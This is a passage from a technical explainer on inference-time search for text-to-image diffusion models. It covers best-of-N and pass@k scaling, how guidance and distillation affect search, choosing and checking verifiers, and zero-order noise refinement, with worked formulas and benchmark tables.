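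They found that the expected best score grew logarithmically for all three verifiers, but their random-search results on the same prompts suggest slightly slower growth, as the normal distribution predicts. The average aesthetic score was 6.06 without search and 6.92 with the best of 54 images. A normal distribution fitted to those two scores predicts 7.09 for 195 images and 7.18 for 390, while a straight line through them on a logarithmic axis predicts 7.20 and 7.35. The measured scores were 7.08 and 7.19. For ImageReward, the normal distribution was also closer than the straight line, though its predictions were slightly too high. The difference is small over a limited range, but extrapolating from a few samples along a straight line will tend to overestimate the gains from a large search.

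So the first language-model finding, that returns diminish, does reappear with images, at least for the scores of the verifier that does the choosing.

### Searching with unfinished-quality drafts

Using fewer steps per candidate also frees compute to try more noises within the search itself. The search can produce quick drafts with few steps, choose the noise that produced the best draft, and rerun only that noise with the full number of steps. With a deterministic sampler, the final image will resemble its draft because both start from the same noise.

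Ma and colleagues tested this with SiT-XL by varying the number of network evaluations used to draft each candidate, while always using 250 for the final image. Using fewer evaluations per draft brought quicker gains but a lower final result than using more. Going beyond 50 evaluations per draft brought minimal further gains. They used 50 evaluations per draft in their other ImageNet experiments, which is about 25 steps because their sampler runs the network twice per step. For FLUX.1-dev, they used 30 steps for both the search and the final image.

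A simple model accounts for these results. Suppose draft and final scores are both normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$. Choosing the best of $N$ drafts then raises the expected final score by $\rho E(N)$ standard deviations. Using fewer steps per draft allows a larger $N$ but lowers $\rho$, because a draft with very few steps predicts the finished image poorly. The table shows the expected gain, in standard deviations, for two search budgets, using correlations invented for illustration.

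| Evaluations per draft | Assumed correlation | Gain with 500 evaluations | Gain with 5,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.57 (50 drafts) | 2.13 (500 drafts) |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.46 (10 drafts) | 2.38 (100 drafts) |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.56 (2 drafts) | 1.87 (20 drafts) |

Drafts with the fewest steps give the best results at the small budget but not at the large one. $E(N)$ grows so slowly that, once a search has many candidates, scoring each one more reliably helps more than having five times as many. Full-quality drafts do worst at both budgets, because raising the correlation from 0.95 to 1 can't make up for having only a fifth as many candidates. A user would want to find the lowest number of steps at which the ranking of drafts mostly agrees with the ranking of finished images. That number will differ between models, and drafts save little compute when a model already needs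 only a few steps.

### When an image is either right or wrong

Prompts with a right-or-wrong check, such as "three cups", follow the pass@k formula instead. For one prompt with a single-draw success rate of $p$, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of images. A benchmark contains many prompts with different values of $p$, so its overall pass@k is the average

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_p\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]$$

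This average behaves differently from the curve for any one prompt. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. One image per prompt gives a success rate of 26%. With 16 images, almost all of the easy half is solved but only 28% of the hard half, so the overall rate is 64%. With 128 images it reaches 96%. If every prompt succeeded 26% of the time, the rate with one image would be the same, but 16 images would raise it to 99%. You therefore can't predict what a search will gain from a single-draw score alone, because the gain depends on how success is spread across prompts.

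Real benchmarks have prompts at many levels of difficulty, and if enough of them have a very small $p$, the share of unsolved prompts follows a power law. To see why, suppose that the density of prompts near $p=0$ has the form $Cp^{\alpha-1}$, where $C$ is a constant and a smaller $\alpha$ means that more prompts are very hard. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so when $k$ is large

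$$1-\text{pass@}k\;\approx\;\int_0^{\infty} C\,p^{\alpha-1}e^{-kp}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$, the gamma function, is just a number that doesn't depend on $k$. The reasoning behind the formula is straightforward. After $k$ images, a search has solved most prompts with $p$ well above $1/k$ and few of those with $p$ well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with $p$ below $1/k$, and this shrinks as a power of $k$.

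The exponent $\alpha$ determines how many more images it takes to reduce failures further. If prompts are spread evenly between $p=0$ and $p=1$, then $\alpha=1$ and the unsolved share is exactly $1/(k+1)$, so doubling the images roughly halves the failures. Halving the failures takes four times as many images at $\alpha=0.5$ and 32 times as many at $\alpha=0.2$. The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to language models has the same form once coverage is high, because $1-c$ is then close to $-ak^b$. Prompts with $p=0$, which the model can never get right, add a share of failures that no amount of sampling removes.

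### What 2,048 images achieved on GenEval

Xie and colleagues tested a far larger budget on GenEval. Their 4.8-billion-parameter SANA 1.5 model scored 0.81 with ordinary generation and 0.96 when they generated 2,048 images for each prompt and selected among them. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other rose the most, from 0.59 to 0.96. The score for assigning the right colours to the right objects rose from 0.65 to 0.87, and the score for counting from 0.86 to 0.97. The same method raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, from 0.42 to 0.87 overall and from 0.04 to 0.75 for object placement.

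Xie and colleagues compare the growth to the log-linear pattern in language models. NVIDIA's *inference scaling* page, in the code documentation, adds a third data point by reporting that the same model scores above 90% with 32 images. A power law for the failure rate, fitted to the scores of 0.81 and 0.96, has an exponent of about 0.2 and predicts a score of 90.6% for 32 images. A straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 87.8%. The power law fits better, but three points, one of them only a lower bound, are weak evidence. If the power law is right, halving the remaining 4% failure rate would take around 60,000 images per prompt.

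Brown and colleagues found that selection with real verifiers stopped improving at around 100 language-model samples, but SANA 1.5 shows no such plateau. Part of the reason is probably how Xie and colleagues built their verifier. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to judge whether an image matched its prompt, using images labelled by GenEval's software. The verifier then compared images in pairs in a knockout tournament. Its training prompts did not overlap with the test prompts, but it was trained to imitate the evaluator, so it was closer to a perfect verifier than most users could build. They had also fine-tuned SANA 1.5 on images that passed the same software's checks, which had already raised its single-image score from 0.72 to 0.81. The result is good evidence that the 2,048 images include correct ones, but weaker evidence that an ordinary verifier would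 select them.

Large searches are also slow. SANA 1.5 generated 0.26 images per second on one A100, a data-centre processor, so generating 2,048 images for a single prompt would take about 2.2 hours. Scoring adds roughly 18% to the computation. Generating 32 images takes about two minutes and achieves more than half of the gain.

### The best model for one image can be the wrong one to search

The model and settings that produce the best single images may not be the best choice for a user who plans to search, because the ranking of two models by their average over prompts can reverse as the budget grows. The table compares the model from the earlier example with an imaginary one that succeeds more often on the easy half of the prompts but almost never on the hard half.

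| Images per prompt | 50% on easy prompts, 2% on hard ones | 80% on easy prompts, 0.2% on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 40% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 52% |
| 128 | 96% | 61% |

The second model is clearly better for a single image. The two perform equally well with four images, and the first is much better with 128.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, found this pattern in real image models. They usually drew 256 images per prompt and estimated pass@k for every smaller budget from the same pool. If $c$ of $n$ images are correct, the estimate for one prompt is

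$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the probability that a random choice of $k$ images from the pool includes at least one correct one. A prompt with 2 correct images out of 256, for example, has an estimated pass@16 of about 12%. For benchmarks with graded scores, they used the expected best score among $k$ images.

On GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval that checks each requirement of a prompt separately, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did best at a guidance scale of 7 when it generated one image per prompt. A scale of 3.5 overtook 7 after a few images and stayed ahead, and even a scale of 1 eventually overtook 7. With stronger guidance, the model solved more prompts reliably, but it also failed to produce an acceptable image in 256 attempts for more of them. Turning guidance off left fewer prompts completely unsolved than a scale of 7 did in five of the six combinations of model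 and benchmark.

This doesn't mean users should turn guidance off. With FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, a scale of 3.5 was ahead at every budget tested, and in Bhatnagar's trial with 16 candidates per prompt, a scale of 7 did best. The budget at which a lower scale becomes better appears to vary with the model and benchmark, and for some models a search of ordinary size may never reach it.

Distillation has a similar effect. To distil a diffusion model, developers train a "student" to generate in a few steps what its "teacher" generates in many, often 50. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. With one image per prompt, the student was ahead in all 20 comparisons. Within 256 images per prompt, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20. The table gives some of the crossover points. On the graded benchmarks, success means reaching a fixed pass mark.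 GenAI-Bench tests how well images follow varied written instructions.

| Benchmark | Teacher and student | Images at which the teacher overtakes | Teacher's lead at 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo | 8 | 6.3 points |
| GenAI-Bench | Sana and Sana-Sprint | 8 | 6.3 points |
| GenAI-Bench | Qwen-Image and Lightning | 4 | 8.3 points |
| GenAI-Bench | Z-Image and Turbo | 8 | 10.8 points |
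| GenEval | Qwen-Image and Lightning | 2 | 1.4 points |
| GenEval | Z-Image and Turbo | 32 | 3.9 points |
| GenEval2 | Z-Image and Turbo | 8 | 15.6 points |

Automatic evaluators make mistakes, and these accumulate when pass@k is measured over many images. An evaluator that wrongly accepts one bad image in 1,000 will accept at least one of 256 bad images about 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the error rate by scoring images against the wrong prompts. The GenEval2 evaluator accepted 1 of 3,200 and the GenAI-Bench evaluator none of 2,108. An image that nearly matches its prompt is more likely to be wrongly accepted than an unrelated one, so they also repeated the analysis requiring at least two correct images per prompt. For the pairs in the table, each crossover then took at most twice as many images, and the teachers kept their leads. The exact crossover point is less certain,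 because with the strictest pass mark Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Sana overtook their students only near the end of the measured range.

### Why distilled models have less to offer a search

The students fell behind because their images for a given prompt were too similar. Wang and colleagues took three prompts that both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its student always got right, and drew 100 images from each model. They measured the distance between images using CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors. The average distance between two of the teacher's images was 2.5 to 3.4 times larger than between two of the student's. A model that keeps producing nearly the same image also repeats its mistakes, so another draw is unlikely to fix them.

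LCM-SDXL, the only student that stayed ahead of its teacher on all four benchmarks, was trained with a different method, consistency distillation, which teaches a student to reach the same endpoint from different points along the teacher's sampling trajectory. Many other methods train the student to match the teacher's overall distribution of images, in a way that tends to favour the most probable ones, or train it against a second network that is trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones.

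To check whether the training method was responsible, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into a four-step student with each of three methods. With DMD2, which matches distributions, the student's best-of-64 results improved early in training and then declined, while its images became more alike. With ADD, which relies on the second network, the student beat the teacher at up to 16 images but trailed it at 32 and 64. With MeanFlow, which learns a shortened version of the teacher's trajectory, the images stayed about as varied as before, and the student beat the teacher at every budget tested. Because the three students shared a teacher, an architecture and training data, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between published models, but it covers only one teacher and one benchmark.

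Guidance can also reduce diversity in distilled models. *DMD2* lost coverage late in training even at a guidance scale of 1, and lost more at higher scales. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports a related effect in a student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When the guidance scale used to build part of its training target rose from 1 to 10, the student's images generally matched their prompts better, but one measure of their diversity fell by 8%. The student ran without guidance, so users could not restore the diversity by lowering the scale when generating images.

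### Choosing a model for a given budget

For graded scores, a short formula gives the budget at which one model overtakes another. Suppose that model A has a higher average score than model B, but B's scores are more spread out. With normally distributed scores, B catches up when

$$E(N)=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}$$

If A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and B has 0.7 and 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, which corresponds to about 10 images. A user could estimate these four numbers from a few dozen images per model before starting a large search. The calculation applies to one prompt, and an average over many prompts gives only a rough guide.

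The comparison also has to account for computation. Wang and colleagues gave teacher and student the same number of images, but a 50-step teacher uses 400 function evaluations for 8 images, and a four-step student could generate 100 images with the same number. A student that does worse at 8 images each might still do better when both use the same amount of computation. But extra images can't always make up for missing variety. On GenEval2, Z-Image's student produced no acceptable image in 256 attempts for 16.8% of prompts, compared with 1.1% for its teacher. A distilled model is probably the sensible choice for a handful of images, or when the user is waiting. The case for the teacher is strongest when plenty of computation is available and the student keeps getting the prompts wrong in the same way, provided the verifier can recognise the teacher's rare successes.

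## Choosing the verifier that picks the image

Extra images only help if the verifier picks a good one. Verifiers measure different things, so two of them can pick different images from the same 64 candidates. A larger search is also more likely to include an image that the verifier overrates.

### What image verifiers measure

An aesthetic predictor estimates how good a picture looks. The version Ma and colleagues used predicts people's ratings, from 0 to 10, by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's vector for the image. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject can still score highly.

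CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to represent both as vectors $v$, and the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\,\max\big(\cos(v_{\text{image}},v_{\text{text}}),\,0\big)$$

CLIPScore is based on the cosine between the CLIP vectors for the image and the prompt, which is larger when the vectors point in more similar directions. An unattractive picture can therefore score high if it matches the prompt. CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor use the same kind of image representation, so a detail that CLIP leaves out affects neither score.

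ImageReward was trained on people's ratings and rankings of images, based on how well they matched the prompt, how good they looked and whether they were harmless.

These three scores have different scales, so averaging them directly would make little sense. Ma and colleagues built an ensemble that ranks the candidates by each score and picks the one with the best average rank. An image ranked 2nd, 3rd and 1st therefore beats one ranked 1st, 1st and 20th.

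Another approach is to ask a vision-language model a yes/no question about the image and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This score can rank two images that would both get a "yes", for example with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.71. Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance trained a verifier of this kind in *RewardDance* (2025). Its main version answers whether one image is better than another for the same prompt. For search, they used a faster version that judges one image at a time.

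### How the choice changes the result

Ma and colleagues compared verifiers on DrawBench, using FLUX.1-dev with 96 noises per prompt. Each row of the table gives all three scores and the language model's grade out of 100 for the images that one verifier selected.

| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
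| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for a higher aesthetic score slightly lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues see this as over-optimisation, since the aesthetic predictor often favours highly stylised images that stray from the prompt. The drops were only 2 or 3%, and the overall grade improved with every verifier. They point out that a search doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only select images that the model could already have produced. Fine-tuning a model to maximise the same scores can make all its images collapse into a single high-scoring style.

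On each verifier's own score, the ensemble gained roughly half to three quarters as much as that verifier did, and it received the best grade. This fits the grading criteria, which included originality and visual quality as well as accuracy. The ensemble's lead over ImageReward is about one point on 200 images, so some of it could be chance.

ImageReward performed best on T2I-CompBench, which mainly tests whether an image matches its prompt. Ma and colleagues used 64 noises per search here. The scores below are out of 100.

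| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 24.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.2 | 51.2 | 58.3 | 25.9 | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CLIPScore | 80.1 | 57.2 | 70.1 | 29.9 | 64.6 | 37.0 |
| ImageReward | 83.0 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 31.5 | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.0 | 59.6 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 66.2 | 37.5 |

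The aesthetic predictor lowered five of the six scores, and it probably also weakened the ensemble, where it had one of three equal votes. Adding a verifier therefore helps only if it measures something the user wants. ImageReward beat CLIPScore even on complex prompts, where the benchmark's evaluator partly relies on CLIP.

On ImageNet, where choosing by a classifier's score had made FID worse, Ma and colleagues also measured precision and recall. As the search grew, precision rose, meaning that more of the generated images looked like real ones. But recall fell, so the images covered less of the variety in real photographs. The perfect verifier for FID avoided this because, unlike a classifier, it scored each candidate by its effect on the statistics of the whole set chosen so far. Losing variety may not matter to someone who needs one picture, but it probably will to someone who needs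 10,000 different ones.

### Why an imperfect verifier sets a ceiling

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones, and that the search returns a random accepted image. If $p$ is the success rate in a single draw, and the verifier accepts correct images with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

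When $p=0.5$, this is $0.45/(0.45+0.05)$, or 90%. When $p=0.1$, it is $0.09/(0.09+0.09)$, or 50%. The formula doesn't include the number of images, $N$, so generating more images makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one but doesn't change the proportion of accepted images that are correct. On the prompt with $p=0.1$, best-of-16 succeeds about 48% of the time with this verifier and 81% with a perfect one. With 64 images, the perfect verifier reaches 99.9% and this one reaches 50%.

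The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

This verifier multiplies the odds of a correct image by nine, however hard the prompt is. That raises even odds to 9 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 1 to 11. Hard prompts therefore need a much stricter verifier, as the table shows.

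| Success rate in a single draw | Accepted images that are correct | Share of wrong images the verifier could accept and still reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

If a second verifier of the same quality made mistakes independently of the first, requiring both to accept would multiply the odds by 81, enough to reach 90% on the prompt with $p=0.1$. But verifiers built on similar models are likely to share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

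In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this kind of ceiling in language models that write code. A model could keep writing programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, which served as the verifier. A much larger set of hidden tests served as the evaluator. Weaker models more often passed the ordinary tests with incorrect programs, so some of them could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

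To model Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues split the tasks into an easy group and a hard group, with success rates of 87% and 13%. The easy group makes up 58% of the tasks. In their model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted program is then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. Unlimited attempts would raise overall accuracy from 56% to only 72%.

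In the experiments, false acceptances also became more common as attempts accumulated, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained. If a hidden bug did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. A wrong image often does less harm than a hidden bug because the user can see and reject it. The case for a small search is therefore stronger when nobody checks the output.

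### When more images make the result worse

Most image verifiers give graded scores, and best-of-N returns the highest-scoring image instead of a random accepted one. As N grows, accuracy can keep improving if the highest scores nearly always go to correct images, but it can fall if a few wrong images score even higher.

Imagine a verifier that ranks every correct image above the wrong ones, except that one image in 1,000 is wrong and gets a higher score than any correct image. The search succeeds if it draws at least one correct image and none of these misleading ones:

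$$P(\text{success})=0.999^N-(0.999-p)^N$$

| Success rate in a single draw | Best number of images | Success with that number | Success with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 99% | 37% |
| 10% | 44 | 95% | 37% |
| 1% | 239 | 72% | 37% |

At first, more images help because they make a correct one more likely. Once a correct image is almost certain, more images mainly add chances of drawing a misleading one. The easy prompt reaches this point after nine images and has the most to lose. The hard prompt keeps improving for much longer but never does as well. (In practice, easy prompts probably produce fewer misleading images, which would delay their decline.)

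This helps to reconcile the ceiling with Snell and colleagues' results. They saw over-optimisation on easy questions, where beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while the calculation above suggests that verifier errors matter more on hard prompts. Both can be true because search reaches a lower maximum accuracy on hard prompts, but a decline is easier to see on easy ones, where accuracy starts high. Beam search also uses the verifier at every step, which may explain why its accuracy fell on easy questions when that of best-of-N did not.

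Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this result. They measured how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal way of choosing outputs. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, their upper bound on the shortfall is

$$\frac{RC}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible true score, $C$ is larger when the model rarely produces the kind of output the ideal method would choose, and $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs. The left-hand term shrinks as the search finds better candidates, while the right-hand term grows as the search finds more of the verifier's mistakes.

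An output has $N$ chances to enter a best-of-N search, so the search is at most $N$ times as likely to return it as a single draw. The mean squared error on the returned outputs is therefore at most $N$ times the usual value, and the typical error, which is its square root, is at most $\sqrt N$ times as large. With 64 images, a verifier's typical error could be up to eight times as large on the images it selects as on ordinary ones. An accuracy test on ordinary images can easily miss this.

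Balancing the two terms gives a best $N$ proportional to $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so a verifier with one eighth of the error would justify a search four times as large. This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues showed that such losses can occur, but some verifiers may avoid them. SANA 1.5, for example, was still improving at 2,048 images with a verifier trained on the evaluator's labels.

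Huang and colleagues also propose InferenceTimePessimism, a search that avoids this decline. It draws $N$ candidates and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It then draws more candidates, accepts each with a probability that rises with how far its score is above the cut-off, and returns the first one it accepts. Many good candidates could be selected, so one extreme score has less influence. A separate setting controls how strongly the search favours high scores, and if it is fixed, the guaranteed level of performance doesn't fall as $N$ grows. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-N improved at first and then became less accurate, but the new method did not decline. The selection rule needs only samples and scores, so it could in principle work with a diffusion model, although the second batch would use more compute.

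### Using the diffusion model's own signals

A separate verifier takes up memory, which can be a problem on a home computer. *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2025) tests whether signals from the diffusion model's own attention maps could replace the verifier. These maps show how strongly each part of the image responds to each word of the prompt. One method it tests, InitNO, calculates a loss that is high if any requested object gets little attention or if two objects overlap too much. InitNO adjusts each noise over ten loss calculations, and the search keeps the noise with the lowest loss.

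The prompts asked for two subjects, such as a bear and a red balloon, and GPT-4o judged whether both were present, recognisable and separate. For pairs of animals on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score rose from 52.6% without InitNO to 79.4% with ten loss calculations. That budget covers only one noise, so the whole gain came from adjusting the noise rather than selecting among several. With 300 calculations, enough for 30 noises, the score was 82.2%. CONFORM, another method, scored 79.2% with ten calculations and 78.5% with 300. Choi and colleagues concluded that no method improved consistently beyond ten calculations, though InitNO's score rose slightly on some sets of prompts.

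The likely reason is that the loss only weakly predicts which finished image will be better. If the correlation between loss and image quality is close to zero, choosing the noise with the lowest loss out of 30 is almost the same as choosing at random.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result with a different signal that doesn't use the prompt. They measured how similar the predicted clean image shortly before the end of denoising was to the finished image, using the representations of CLIP or DINO, another image model. On ImageNet, this similarity worked as a substitute for a classifier's score. On DrawBench, however, selecting among 16 images with the CLIP version raised ImageReward only from 0.97 to 1.04 and slightly lowered the aesthetic score. How little an image changes at the end of denoising is evidently a poor indicator of whether it follows a complicated prompt.

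### Larger verifiers and faster ones

In *RewardDance*, Wu and colleagues varied the verifier's size from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. They used it to search with Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image model. People then checked whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts.

| Verifier size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | Score of the selected images |
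|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | 74.1 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 75.1 |
| 2 | 69.6% | 76.3 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 78.4 |
| 8 | 71.9% | 79.3 |
| 26 | 80.9% | 80.5 |

The smallest verifier added one point and the largest added more than six. Accuracy on image pairs from the verifier's own training source was a less reliable guide, since the 4-billion-parameter version did worse on those pairs than the 2-billion one. A user comparing verifiers should therefore test them on images from other sources. The human judgements make this good evidence that a better verifier improves a search, but ByteDance was testing its own verifier on its own model.

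A larger verifier also takes longer to run, which matters most with distilled models that can generate an image in a single step. For these models, Bucciarelli and colleagues built a verifier that reads the generator's internal activations partway through the network, so it can score a candidate without running the remaining layers, decoding the image into pixels, or encoding it again. With SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator, the verifier reduced the time to generate and score one candidate from 277 to 102 milliseconds.

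The system still has to finish and decode the winning image, so the saving for a whole search is smaller, at 34% for two candidates, 49% for four and 54% for six. Bucciarelli and colleagues also gave both verifiers the same time and compared their GenEval scores. Without a search, SANA-Sprint scored 71.6%.

| Time per prompt | Standard verifier | Verifier on internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
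| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

The faster verifier helped most at the smallest budget, where it doubled the number of candidates. By 1,650 milliseconds, its lead had shrunk to half a point. Making its language model three times larger lowered the score at 1,100 milliseconds from 80.5% to 78.4%, so larger size, which helped in the ByteDance experiments, doesn't necessarily help under a tight time limit.

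About 63% of the training images were correct, and ordinary training left the verifier too inclined to answer "yes". Giving the wrong images more weight in training raised the score from 76.3% to 80.5%. This fits the ceiling calculation, in which accepting too many wrong images lowers the highest score that search can reach.

One limitation of these results is that GenEval's evaluator both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the verifier was trained to match the evaluator that graded it. Another is that the verifier depends on one generator's activations, so Bucciarelli and colleagues had to train a new version for PixArt-α-DMD. That version cut verification time by 48% but scored about the same as the standard verifier. The proportional time saving would be smaller with a model that takes 30 steps per image, because generation takes up most of the time.

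### Checking for over-optimisation

The most direct check is to score the selected images with a separate evaluator at several values of $N$. If the verifier's score keeps rising while the evaluator's score stalls or falls, the search is too large for that verifier. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors in their programs if they had used the ordinary tests as both verifier and evaluator. Ideally, the evaluator should work differently from the verifier, because two image models with different names may still share training data or an image representation. For example, an object detector could check the images chosen by a preference model.

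People should also look at some of the selected images, because automatic evaluators make errors and, as Bhatnagar found, don't always agree with human judges. A fair test shows each selected image beside a random draw for the same prompt without revealing which is which. It makes sense to focus on hard prompts, where a wrong choice is most likely. Small tests can't establish that a verifier is strict enough for these prompts. A verifier that accepts none of 300 wrong images in a test could still accept as many as 1% of wrong images overall. That is about the highest rate that allows 90% accuracy when the model succeeds once in ten draws.

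Neither check will necessarily reveal a loss of diversity, since each selected image may look fine by itself. A user can measure the loss by repeating the search several times for one prompt with fresh noises and comparing the average CLIP distance between the winners with that between ordinary draws. The user can also view winners for different prompts side by side, because a verifier that gives one style higher scores can make a whole collection look alike.

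## Drawing fresh noises or refining a good one

After a search has generated and scored a few images for a prompt, it can use the rest of its compute budget on fresh noises, as in best-of-N, or on variations of the noise that produced the highest-scoring image. Test-time compute for language models can similarly go to new attempts or to revisions of earlier ones. Snell and colleagues found that revision alone worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of the two worked best on harder ones. If this carries over to images, refinement should work well on easy prompts, where the first image is often nearly right, and hard prompts should need some fresh noises too.

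### Zero-order search, step by step

Ma and colleagues call their method for refining a noise "zero-order" because it uses only the verifier's scores and not their gradients. It works like this:

1. Draw a random noise as the pivot.
2. Draw a few neighbours, which are noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each neighbour with a deterministic sampler and score it with the verifier.
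4. Make the highest-scoring neighbour the new pivot and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Simply adding more noise to the pivot would be a bad way to make neighbours. An initial noise is a vector of tens of thousands of random numbers or more, and vectors that long nearly all have the same length. Extra noise would make the vector longer than any starting noise the model met in training. Bhatnagar, who tested a similar search, avoids this by mixing the pivot $z$ with a fresh noise $\varepsilon$:

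$$z'=\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,z+\lambda\,\varepsilon$$

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the neighbour has about the same length as the pivot. With $\lambda=0$ the neighbour is identical to the pivot, and with $\lambda=1$ it is a fresh noise. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is about 37% as far from the pivot as an unrelated noise is.

The size of the step matters more than the number of neighbours. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that small steps made the search slightly worse and less efficient. Large steps gave the best Inception Score, but FID worsened beyond about 1,000 function evaluations. Using more than four neighbours per round added little.

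### How local search compares with best-of-N

Ma and colleagues gave both methods 2,880 NFE per DrawBench prompt on FLUX.1-dev. That is enough for 96 fresh noises or about 48 rounds of zero-order search with two neighbours each.

| Verifier | Its score with best-of-N | Its score with zero-order search | Overall grade with best-of-N | Overall grade with zero-order search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 6.33 | 86.04 | 85.90 |
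| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 0.81 | 86.15 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | 1.58 | 1.50 | 87.09 | 86.22 |
| Ensemble | – | – | 88.18 | 87.25 |

Best-of-N scored higher in every comparison, though the gaps look small. Zero-order search, for example, raised ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.50, which is 87% of best-of-N's gain. But a small gap can represent a lot of computation, because the best score grows slowly with the number of images. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-N would have needed only about 40 images to reach 1.50.

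On ImageNet, best-of-N with a classifier as the verifier reduced the variety of images, which worsened FID. Local search lessened this loss of variety while the Inception Score kept rising. Ma and colleagues used zero-order search for their best FID results and best-of-N for their best Inception Scores.

Both results follow from zero-order search staying close to where it started. A random starting noise is usually mediocre, and the search must use its early rounds to improve on it. Best-of-N draws from the whole space of noises, so it reaches rare high-scoring ones sooner. Staying local helps when the aim is a large and varied set of images, because each image starts from a different noise and the search can't move all of them towards the few kinds of picture that the classifier scores highest. Larger steps weaken this effect, which fits the worse FID.

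A simple calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Measure verifier scores in standard deviations from the prompt's average, and suppose that they are normally distributed and that the scores of a noise and its neighbour have correlation $r$. If the pivot scores $s$, its neighbours score $rs$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A neighbour is then more likely than a fresh noise to beat a target score $t$ if

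$$s>t\,\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

With $r=0.8$, a value chosen for illustration, a pivot's neighbours are at least as likely as fresh noises to beat the target only if the pivot scores at least halfway from the average to the target. About 2.3% of fresh noises beat a target of 2, compared with about 9% of neighbours around a pivot that scores 1.5 and only 0.04% around an average pivot. Smaller steps require a better pivot, one that scores three quarters of the way to the target when $r=0.96$. It therefore makes sense to draw several fresh noises first and refine only the best.

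### Starting from the best of four

Bhatnagar tried combining fresh draws with refinement in a side experiment, part of a study that mainly compares best-of-N with a fine-tuned model. The search drew four fresh noises for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then ran three more rounds of four noises, each near the best one so far. It returned the image with the highest verifier score among all 16, so it took as much compute as best-of-16.

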